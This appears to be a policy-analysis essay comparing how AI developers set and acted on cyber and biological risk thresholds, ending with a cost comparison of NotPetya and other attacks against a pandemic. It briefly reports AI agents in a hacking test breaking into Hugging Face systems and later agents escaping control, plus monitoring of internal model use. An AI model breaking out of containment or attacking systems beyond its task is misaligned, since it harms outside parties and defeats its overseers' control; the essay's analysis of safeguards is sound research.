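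OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model wasn't consistent enough, and used CVE-Bench to measure consistency. It ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, so the three-point difference between the two models amounts to about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI didn't publish the pass mark. Either the mark fell within that gap, or the Safety Advisory Group gave weight to other evidence, which OpenAI says it also reviewed. Outsiders can't tell which, and the models scored so closely on this test that the line between them looks rather arbitrary.

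Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a less consistent improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but its success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was slightly lower, at 72% compared with 75%. The general-purpose version of GPT-5.2 did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, although Irregular ran it with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture", and these results support that description and indicate that OpenAI was acting on doubt about the model's abilities.

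Still, it took more evidence to raise doubt in cyber than it had in biology. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology even though it fell short of the experts' consensus score on two written tests and was no better than older models at virology troubleshooting. In cyber, a model could stay below High by falling short on a single test.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions. The biological threshold concerns helping a novice, which a model can do without matching an expert. The cyber threshold mostly concerns automation, and a model that can't complete an attack hasn't automated it. If OpenAI is right that every severe attack needs all three skills, a model that clearly lacks one of them is below the threshold. But GPT-5.2-Codex didn't clearly lack consistency. A developer required to show that it was safely below High would have struggled to do so with a score of 87%,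 especially since OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds.

The High rating also led to different protections in biology and cyber. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, usable help with dual-use biology, and planned exceptions for vetted researchers. With GPT-5.3-Codex, anyone who logged in could use the high-risk dual-use cyber capabilities by default, under monitoring. Only frequent users of these capabilities had to prove their identity, through the scheme announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI explained that defenders rely on the same techniques as attackers and should find them easier to get. The argument from defensive value therefore affected the protections that came with a High rating, even though OpenAI hadn't used it to avoid the rating.

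### A complaint about safeguards inside OpenAI

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully inside the company. The group said that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards at High in cyber, and that releasing the model without them broke SB 53, the California law on such frameworks, in force since January 2026. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

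OpenAI replied that the complaint misread the framework. In the system card, it had called the wording ambiguous and said it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported that view. The spokesperson also said the company was confident it had complied with the law.

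The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. The group argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the text unambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

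Whatever the legal answer, OpenAI applied precaution inconsistently. It added protections because it was unsure whether the model was High in cyber. It was also unsure how autonomous the model was, but it did not treat that as a reason to add protections. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, and in its account of the simulated networks it credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy". Consistent precaution would have required the internal safeguards until OpenAI could show that they were unnecessary.

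OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency to act against instructions. But it reviewed the activity afterwards, so the monitoring couldn't stop harm as it happened, and OpenAI conceded that this wouldn't be enough for a formal case that internal use was safe.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a test of hacking ability broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the kind of danger behind the complaint. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the intrusion and the first evidence about the company's next model, Astra, as signs of growing risk.

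### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to a finding in 25 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical in cyber. Astra was not involved in the intrusion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests. Every earlier model had been at High or below.

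Because Critical calls for safeguards during development, the doubt immediately affected work inside OpenAI. The company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and could interrupt risky activity. It compared this response with its June 2025 warning about biology. By August 2026, OpenAI was acting on uncertainty about cyber as quickly as it ever had on uncertainty about biology.

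OpenAI's response was narrower than its promise to halt development at Critical might suggest. In August 2026 it stopped some work on Astra and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for future versions until it had set new security requirements, then restarted the main one on 28 August. It formally placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, when it already considered the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI could say it had kept its promise, because the promise applied to models that had reached Critical and not to models that might have. The effect of such a promise can therefore depend heavily on when the developer makes a formal finding.

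On 1 September OpenAI stopped describing the rating as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. Its evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI put limited trust in this score because Astra might have encountered the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about.

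The more direct evidence came from tests in which experts set Astra to attack widely used, well-protected software. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. OpenAI had Astra try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

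These trials were far closer to the threshold than any test OpenAI had reported in 2025, because Astra worked alone against real products and used flaws nobody had told it about. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

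Even so, the evidence didn't settle every part of the definition. A model can reach Critical by developing working attacks on zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described complete successes against one browser and one operating system. Irregular found zero-day attacks affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no success against a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they must be. A strict reader could have kept Astra at High with a warning, but OpenAI took the more cautious view.

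OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It first gave the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards on the general version could mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted this, at least at launch, to reduce the risk of misuse. The restrictions were tighter than those on GPT-5.3-Codex.

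A Critical rating did not prevent Astra's general release. OpenAI's framework allows a release if the company judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI's leadership made that judgment for Astra on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Axios had described Critical differently in December 2025, as the level at which a model is unsafe to release to the public.

### Biology stayed at High

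OpenAI kept Astra at High in biology and still described that rating as a precaution. It ran four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, with pass marks based on experts' scores.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
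| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model trained to refuse may be able to answer questions it declines. Astra passed three of the four tests under this method. Its result on tacit knowledge depended entirely on counting refusals, which added almost 27 points. OpenAI also suspected that two tests had become too easy to be useful, and it said that trials in real laboratories might still change its conclusion.

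Progress on one test had been slow. ChatGPT agent had scored below the median expert's 42% on published protocols in July 2025, and Astra's unadjusted score was still just below 42%. The virology results were more worrying. Astra's scores on two versions of SecureBio's virology test were the highest SecureBio had seen, and SecureBio also saw improvements on biology tasks that Astra performed as an agent. These results did not establish that Astra could help a novice cause severe harm.

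OpenAI was more confident that Astra was below Critical in biology. It chose four prediction tasks as harmless stand-ins for the skills needed to design a new threat, and Astra fell short of the provisional threshold on all four. Three of the tasks used unpublished data, so Astra was unlikely to have seen the answers. OpenAI acknowledged that suitable thresholds were hard to choose, and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

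OpenAI had therefore acted on biological risk, which it still hadn't confirmed by September 2026, before it acted on cyber risk, which it had confirmed. This doesn't make the biology decision a mistake, because precautions are supposed to come before proof and the tests still couldn't rule out the danger. But it weakens any claim that biology came first because the evidence for it was more advanced. In July 2025 OpenAI had reason to think its models were closer to High in biology than in cyber, but it was relying on expert judgement and a sense of the trend, not on a demonstration of harm. Harm is much easier to demonstrate in cyber tests, because testers can let a model attack real software in a closed laboratory but can't ethically let a novice make a pathogen.

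### Decisions after the release of Astra

OpenAI again paused training its most powerful models in late September 2026, after further incidents in which its agents escaped control. It resumed in October with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical, up from High for the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access over the following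 weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work, such as authorised break-in tests.

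## Google's Gemini 2.5: early warnings in both cyber and biology

Google DeepMind had written thresholds for both risks, and in 2025 its models set off the early warning for each. The first alert was for cyber uplift, set off by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift by 1 August, when Google published its model card. An alert falls short of the danger level, but Google had to decide how to respond to each one, so its choices are a good check on whether Anthropic and OpenAI were typical.

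### The cyber alert

Google was slow to disclose the cyber alert. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (a short report on a model's abilities and safety), and Fortune (2025) found on 9 April that the card was still missing. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, mentions tests under the company's safety framework but gives no results. The version dated 9 May reports that the March model had reached the cyber alert.

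Google used two sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The older set tests whether a model can carry out attacks alone. Google acknowledged that this set can't rule out uplift, because a model might still help a person with stages of an attack that the challenges leave out. So it added a "key skills" set, which tests researching a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Both sets have easy challenges (college student level), medium ones (graduate student level) and hard ones (experienced professional level). The table gives the number solved. The June figures come from Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

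| Model | Attacks alone: easy, medium, hard | Key skills: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, March version | 75 of 76, 10 of 13, 1 of 13 | 6 of 8, 11 of 28, 4 of 12 |
| 2.5 Pro, May version | no new results | 5 of 8, 13 of 28, 4 of 12 |
| 2.5 Pro, June report | 74 of 76, 11 of 13, 1 of 13 | 7 of 8, 14 of 28, 6 of 12 |
| Deep Think, August | 73 of 76, 13 of 13, 3 of 13 | 6 of 8, 17 of 28, 4 of 12 |

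Google didn't publish the score that triggers the alert. The March model reached that score after solving 21 of the 48 key skills challenges, including only a third of the hard ones, so the alert seems to be set well below the danger level, as Google intended.

By June, Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve half of the hard key skills challenges, which Google called surprising. The number of attempts may explain part of its lead over older models. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts but the other models 10 to 30. A model with a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts and 92% within 50. Deep Think's lower score on the hard challenges doesn't show that it was less capable, because Google had since made some of the challenges more realistic and harder.

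Outside testers also examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, using simulated company networks with realistic flaws and security controls. They tested whether the model could improve an attacker's methods or speed up repetitive work. They found a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google published no figures from these tests.

### The biology alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro had stayed below the CBRN alert threshold. Google found that the model gave accurate and detailed technical answers but could not consistently get a user through the hardest stages of making a weapon. An outside team of specialists, acting as attackers, used it to plan an attack and judged its steps too broad to be of much use.

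Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry, and its written answers were often more detailed. But it still didn't get users through every difficult stage, a shortcoming Google had also found in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google raised the alert mainly because of a more thorough exercise. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it would help substantially more than web search with some parts of an attack.

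Google said it added this exercise for Deep Think, so the alert may partly reflect closer examination. The same experts might have found something worrying in Gemini 2.5 Pro too. In early results, outside testers of Deep Think saw better planning and some usable technical help, but also occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Those errors matter because Google's CBRN threshold concerns attackers with few resources, who may have nobody to check the model's advice.

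Google decided that it needed more study to tell whether Deep Think had reached the CBRN danger level. Much like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it could not rule the danger out.

### Different responses to the two alerts

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), most plans for responding to an alert are supposed to centre on protections, but an alert doesn't trigger them automatically. If the model is still far from the danger level, Google may only do more testing. If the available protections aren't good enough, it may pause release or development.

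After the cyber alert, Google promised to test more often and speed up work on protections. It repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version and found that the model was still below the danger level. In the June technical report, Google said it was still putting the response plan in place, although people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro since March. By August, Google said it had deployed cyber protections, but it didn't say what they were or how well they worked.

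Google had protections against biological misuse ready when it released Deep Think. It had added measures to block dangerous answers, and it monitored use through automated screening followed by human review. It could disable the accounts of people who seriously misused the model. It also had testers try to get around these measures. Before the launch, Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the protections were sufficient. The framework requires such a review for a model that has reached the danger level, and Google carried one out while still unsure whether Deep Think had reached it.

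Google acted faster on the biology alert than on the cyber one, built a more complete set of protections and explained them in far more detail. This is partly because it had less reason to hurry on cyber. It judged both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think to be below the cyber danger level, but was undecided about whether Deep Think had reached the biology one.

The cyber conclusion is harder to assess. Google's threshold required a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, but Google didn't report any attempt to measure directly whether a model could achieve this. It relied on challenge results, which its cybersecurity experts reviewed, and noted that the models still struggled with the hardest tasks. In biology, it had asked experts to estimate how much the model would help an attacker, and it could have asked security professionals a similar question about cost.

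Even so, a rough calculation suggests that Google was probably right. Suppose a model can do a share *f* of the work in an attack for almost nothing, and people do the rest at the usual cost. The total cost falls to 1 − *f* of what it was, so a tenfold reduction requires *f* to be at least 90%. A model that fails half or more of the professional-level challenges is unlikely to do that much of the work, though it can also help people finish tasks that it can't complete alone, which the calculation ignores. But a tenfold reduction is a demanding standard. Google's CBRN threshold has no such figure, so it is much harder to tell whether a model has met it.

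### Equal security against theft, for different reasons

In February 2025, Google recommended level 2 security against theft for both cyber and biology, on a five-level scale developed by RAND, a research organisation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), issued on 22 September, kept level 2 for both and gave examples of possible measures, such as access controls, secure storage and monitoring for suspicious activity.

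For biology, Google argued that a leaked model could be highly damaging because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against. But it thought the people who would gain the most from the model were unlikely to be able to steal it. This argument is incomplete because a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them for anyone to use.

For cyber, Google acknowledged that the potential thieves were more formidable, because well-resourced states might want a model that was good at cyberattacks. It still recommended only level 2, arguing that AI could also improve defences, that society could adapt, and that the risk didn't justify slowing innovation with stricter security. This recommendation depends heavily on AI's value for cyber defence. If better models helped attackers much more than defenders, then by Google's reasoning, cyber would need stronger security than biology.

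In the September framework, Google also dropped the tenfold cost reduction from its cyber threshold, along with the separate threshold for automated attacks on weakly defended organisations. It replaced them with a single threshold for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It also began measuring that help against a world without generative AI, as it already did for CBRN, instead of against the AI tools of 2024.

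In April 2026, Google raised the recommended security for both risks to a new level, "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also created a lower threshold only for CBRN. This threshold, called a tracked capability level, covers models that could help cause significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches it needs protections and a review of the remaining risk. Google said it might add other tracked capability levels later. The lack of one for cyber is surprising, because large numbers of smaller attacks are one of the most plausible ways for AI to increase harm from hacking.

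### The cyber alert in later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* states that Google continued to assess both risks under its framework. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert level but stayed below the danger level, and Google kept its protections in place, according to a summary of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to Google's documents.

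In June 2025, Google thought that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the cyber danger level within a few months. It later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below that level, but it had rewritten the threshold in between, so the finding can't be directly compared with the earlier forecast. Outsiders also can't learn much about how close the newest model is to the danger level from an alert that stays on across several models. Under the 2026 framework, Google can reset an alert if it judges that a model is still far from the danger level and the risk remains acceptable. A reset could make the alert more informative again, but it could also hide steady progress if Google doesn't publish the old and new alert levels.

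### Amazon, Meta and xAI

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member of the forum has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, so other developers' written policies don't show a general neglect of cyber. But naming a risk is a weaker commitment than setting a threshold for it, as Anthropic's 2025 policy shows.

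Stelling and colleagues quote Amazon's thresholds for both risks. The CBRN threshold covers a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon. The cyber threshold covers one that would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks that exploit them. Amazon compares the model's help with the same baseline in both cases, publicly available research and tools.

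Meta's February 2025 framework also set thresholds for both cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. But when Meta released the Llama 4 models that April, it published their weights, so it couldn't force people who downloaded them to use filters for either risk.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, trained its model to refuse dangerous requests in both fields. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company singled out requests that would make it easier to develop CBRN or cyber weapons. Such training is not the same as a real-time classifier. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again covers both risks, with tests of dual-use ability in each.

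Anthropic had no cyber threshold in 2025, but OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all did, so the lack of one can't be attributed to developers in general. It is more accurate to say that developers took less precaution against cyber risk than against biological risk. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each strengthened their biological protections without having established that this was necessary, and none of them announced comparable protections for cyber. Google fits this pattern least, because it raised its cyber alert first and had some cyber protections running by August, even though it believed its models were below the danger level.

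## NotPetya and the argument that one cyberattack does limited damage

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated this argument most clearly in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on AI risk that he published on his personal blog on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The essay is a later account of the company's thinking, published eight months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, but Kaplan had compared death tolls in much the same way when ASL-3 was activated.

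Amodei worries most about biology because a biological attack could be extremely destructive and is hard to defend against. People with the skill to make a biological weapon seldom want to commit mass murder, and he fears that a capable model would give that skill to people who do. A contagious agent spreads on its own, while defenders need time to organise detection, vaccines and treatment, and he thinks an attack could kill millions.

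He also expects AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat to computer systems, and notes that they have already happened, unlike AI-led biological attacks. But he considers them "much less likely to kill people, certainly not at the scale of biological attacks". Separately, he argues that cyber defence may be able to keep up with attacks.

Amodei concedes that people who could carry out a biological attack may not want to, because the work takes months, the attacker might be infected, and it is hard to choose the victims. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he argues that somebody only has to do it once. His case therefore depends on how bad the worst event could be, and the worst cyberattacks so far are a good test of the cyber half.

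### How NotPetya spread and why it stopped

Russian military intelligence released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 to paralyse Ukrainian organisations. The attackers had gained access to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting, and sent out the malware as an update. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how NotPetya then reached large multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

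Once inside a company, NotPetya spread from machine to machine without human help. It used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency and another tool that collected administrators' passwords. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that the leaked tool exploited, but many companies had not installed it. NotPetya could also take a password from an unpatched computer and use it to enter a patched one. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but the attackers had kept no record of the decryption keys, so paying was useless.

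Microsoft (2017) counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that encountered NotPetya and saw infections in 64 other countries. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

The NotPetya outbreak was short because of how the attackers had built the malware. MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017), a security researcher's analysis from that week, explains that NotPetya searched for new victims only on each infected computer's local network. It finished searching before it shut the computer down about an hour later. WannaCry, a worm released the month before, searched the whole internet and could have kept spreading indefinitely. It stopped causing damage only because it contained a kill switch that an outsider could trigger.

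Defenders therefore deserve little of the credit for limiting either outbreak. A future attacker could combine NotPetya's destructiveness with WannaCry's reach and leave out the kill switch, so these two cases are weak evidence of a natural limit on the damage one cyberattack can do.

### What NotPetya cost

Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly and collected the costs they reported.

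| Company | Reported cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Production, research and sales stopped for a time, and some vaccine orders went unfilled |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Customers of its European business still faced delays six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Worldwide distribution suffered |
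| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | Hospitals had trouble using its dictation and transcription services |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Some sites had no email for days |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Partly separate systems limited the damage |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the companies' customers lost four times as much, $7.3 billion, because they couldn't get the goods and services they depended on. The total is about $9.1 billion.

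That total is uncertain. The first version of the study put the customers' losses at $15 billion, as *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported, and the 2021 revision halved that figure. The list of companies also leaves out Ukrainian firms, government agencies and hospitals, although most of the damage was in Ukraine. Tom Bossert, then the White House homeland security adviser, put the full cost at more than $10 billion.

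The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to CNN (2018). The attack's $10 billion in damage is still far below the hundreds of billions of dollars at which OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins.

The study also supports Amodei because the losses spread only one step, to the customers of the companies that NotPetya hit, whereas a biological virus has no comparable tendency to stop after one step. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on those customers' own customers or on the hit companies' suppliers. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most, but the affected customers kept up investment and employment by borrowing and spending their reserves.

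### Harm to patients and an accident at CrowdStrike

Company accounts don't record injuries and deaths. In June 2024, criminals launched a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. NHS England reported that the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's unexpected death during the disruption.

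McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, measured the harm more broadly by comparing American hospitals during ransomware attacks with hospitals that had not been attacked. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The true number is higher because the estimate leaves out younger patients and other countries, but the deaths measured so far number in the dozens.

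A single fault can do widespread damage when many organisations rely on the same software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

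CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, though technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Nobody had intended harm, and the data on the computers survived. An attacker who controlled the same update system could have tried to destroy the data. The NotPetya attackers had done much the same through a tax program used mainly in one country.

### The comparison with COVID-19

The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, including deaths from overstretched health care. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund projected that the pandemic would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Nearly 1,400 attacks as costly as NotPetya would be needed to match that sum, and they would probably cause a tiny fraction of the deaths.

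This is strong evidence that a pandemic can do more harm than any cyberattack so far, but weaker evidence about biological attacks, because nobody has shown that COVID-19 was one. Amodei observes that the terrorists and mass murderers he discusses had not used contagious agents, because they could not make or obtain them. If only past attacks counted, cyber would look like the more expensive danger. Biology looks far more dangerous only when the comparison includes possible future attacks, and a fair comparison would then have to include future cyberattacks too.

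### Adding up ordinary attacks

Amodei's argument concerns the damage from one attack, but a model that helps criminals could cause harm by increasing the number of attacks. Anthropic had described this danger in the Claude Opus 4 system card, where it estimated that an average cyberattack on a large company causes millions or tens of millions of dollars in damage, and that all cyberattacks together directly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

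If attacks became 10% more common and each did as much damage as before, the extra cost would be:

- at the low estimate, 10% × $100 billion = $10 billion a year
- at the high estimate, 10% × $1 trillion = $100 billion a year

That equals the damage from roughly one to ten NotPetyas every year, even if no single attack were exceptional. An additional 1,000 attacks costing $10 million each would reach the lower figure. At the higher figure, the added losses would reach hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years, though OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether a developer should add up separate attacks this way.

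Besides increasing the number of attempted attacks, a model could raise the share that succeed and the average damage from each success. Total losses are the product of these three factors, so a 10% rise in each would increase losses by about 33% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33).

These sums are uncertain and may overstate the damage. Anthropic cited no source for its range, and the top is ten times the bottom. Additional attacks might mostly hit smaller victims with less to lose. Part of the cost is ransom, which moves money to criminals without destroying anything. The calculation also assumes that the model causes the whole increase, but some of the criminals might have succeeded with other tools.

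*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The ransom demands went as high as $500,000, so the total demanded was at most $8.5 million. No developer would call that a catastrophe, but thousands of people could do the same.

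### Weighing frequent losses against a rare pandemic

This comparison of the two risks multiplies the yearly chance of a pandemic by the harm it would do. It assumes that releasing a model without biological protections would add a small chance each year of a pandemic that killed 10 million people and cost $10 trillion, both somewhat less than for COVID-19. All the numbers in this table are hypothetical, including the two values placed on a life.

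| Added chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected economic cost per year | Total, with a life valued at $1 million | Total, with a life valued at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion | $11 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $110 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | $100 billion | $200 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The 10% rise in cyberattacks would cost $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Biological risk is clearly greater if the added chance of a pandemic is 1 in 100, but cyber risk is probably greater if that chance is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,000, the ranges of expected harm overlap almost completely, so which risk is greater depends on which estimate of cyber losses is right and how heavily lives should be weighted. Nobody has measured the probability, and Amodei doesn't estimate it.

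If only deaths count, biological risk ranks above cyber risk in every row of the table. The American hospital study implies about 7 to 11 deaths a year among Medicare patients, so a 10% increase in attacks would add roughly one. Even if the worldwide increase were a hundred times larger, it would be well below the 1,000 expected deaths in the table's first row. Amodei's claim about deaths is therefore consistent with these estimates, but it doesn't follow that the financial harm from cyberattacks is small.

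A defender of Anthropic's choice could add that a developer can notice a rise in cyberattacks and tighten its protections before most of the damage is done, but could not do the same in a pandemic. Averages don't capture this difference. It is a good reason to take precautions earlier in biology, but it depends on somebody noticing the rise in cyberattacks. Estimates of yearly cyber losses range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 10% rise could easily go undetected. A developer that planned to react to evidence of harm would need a much better way to measure it.

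### Whether the worst cyberattack is still to come

The average is also a poor guide to the largest attacks. Cyber losses may be fat-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total. In a simple fat-tailed model, the chance that an attack costs more than *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, so a smaller α makes extreme losses more likely.

Suppose an attack costing at least $10 billion happens once every ten years. An attack costing at least $1 trillion would then happen once every 1,000 years if α is 1, or once every 100,000 years if α is 2. One or two very large attacks are too few to tell which value is closer to the truth, so the absence of a trillion-dollar attack so far is weak evidence that one is practically impossible. AI could also change the odds by enabling more people to attempt a large attack.

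In 2023, Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, about a quarter of the IMF's projected cost for COVID-19. In 2015, Lloyd's estimated that a cyberattack that blacked out much of the north-eastern United States would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion.

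Both scenarios reach OpenAI's level of severe economic harm. But the modellers assume that the attack succeeds and calculate the consequences, so the figures are better evidence of the size of the loss than of its likelihood. Lloyd's also sells insurance against such events, which gives it a reason to be interested in alarming scenarios.

A cyberattack would most plausibly kill large numbers of people by disabling power or water supplies, because a long failure would affect hospitals, heating and sanitation at once. The attacks on Ukraine's power supply caused much shorter outages. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off about 230,000 customers for one to six hours. A year later, another attack cut power equal to about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption for just over an hour.

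The second case is less reassuring than the short blackout suggests. Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded that the attackers had tried and failed to damage equipment when operators turned the power back on, which could have caused an outage of weeks or months. A model that helped attackers correct their mistakes could matter more in an attack like this than in an ordinary data theft.

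### Restoring systems and containing malware

The best reply to these objections is that people can rebuild computer systems, whereas deaths in a pandemic are permanent. Maersk had to reinstall almost everything, but it handled most of its business by hand, and its volume fell by only 20% during the ten days of rebuilding. Companies can also limit the spread of malware by separating their networks, as WPP's experience shows. They can patch their software, keep backups and disconnect infected machines.

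These advantages depend on outside help. Maersk could draw on suppliers and computer specialists whose own systems still worked. If an attack disabled thousands of companies in many countries, they would all need the same specialists and replacement machines, and might have to find them without working phones or payments. Even a successful recovery can come too late for some people, as the delayed blood tests in London showed.

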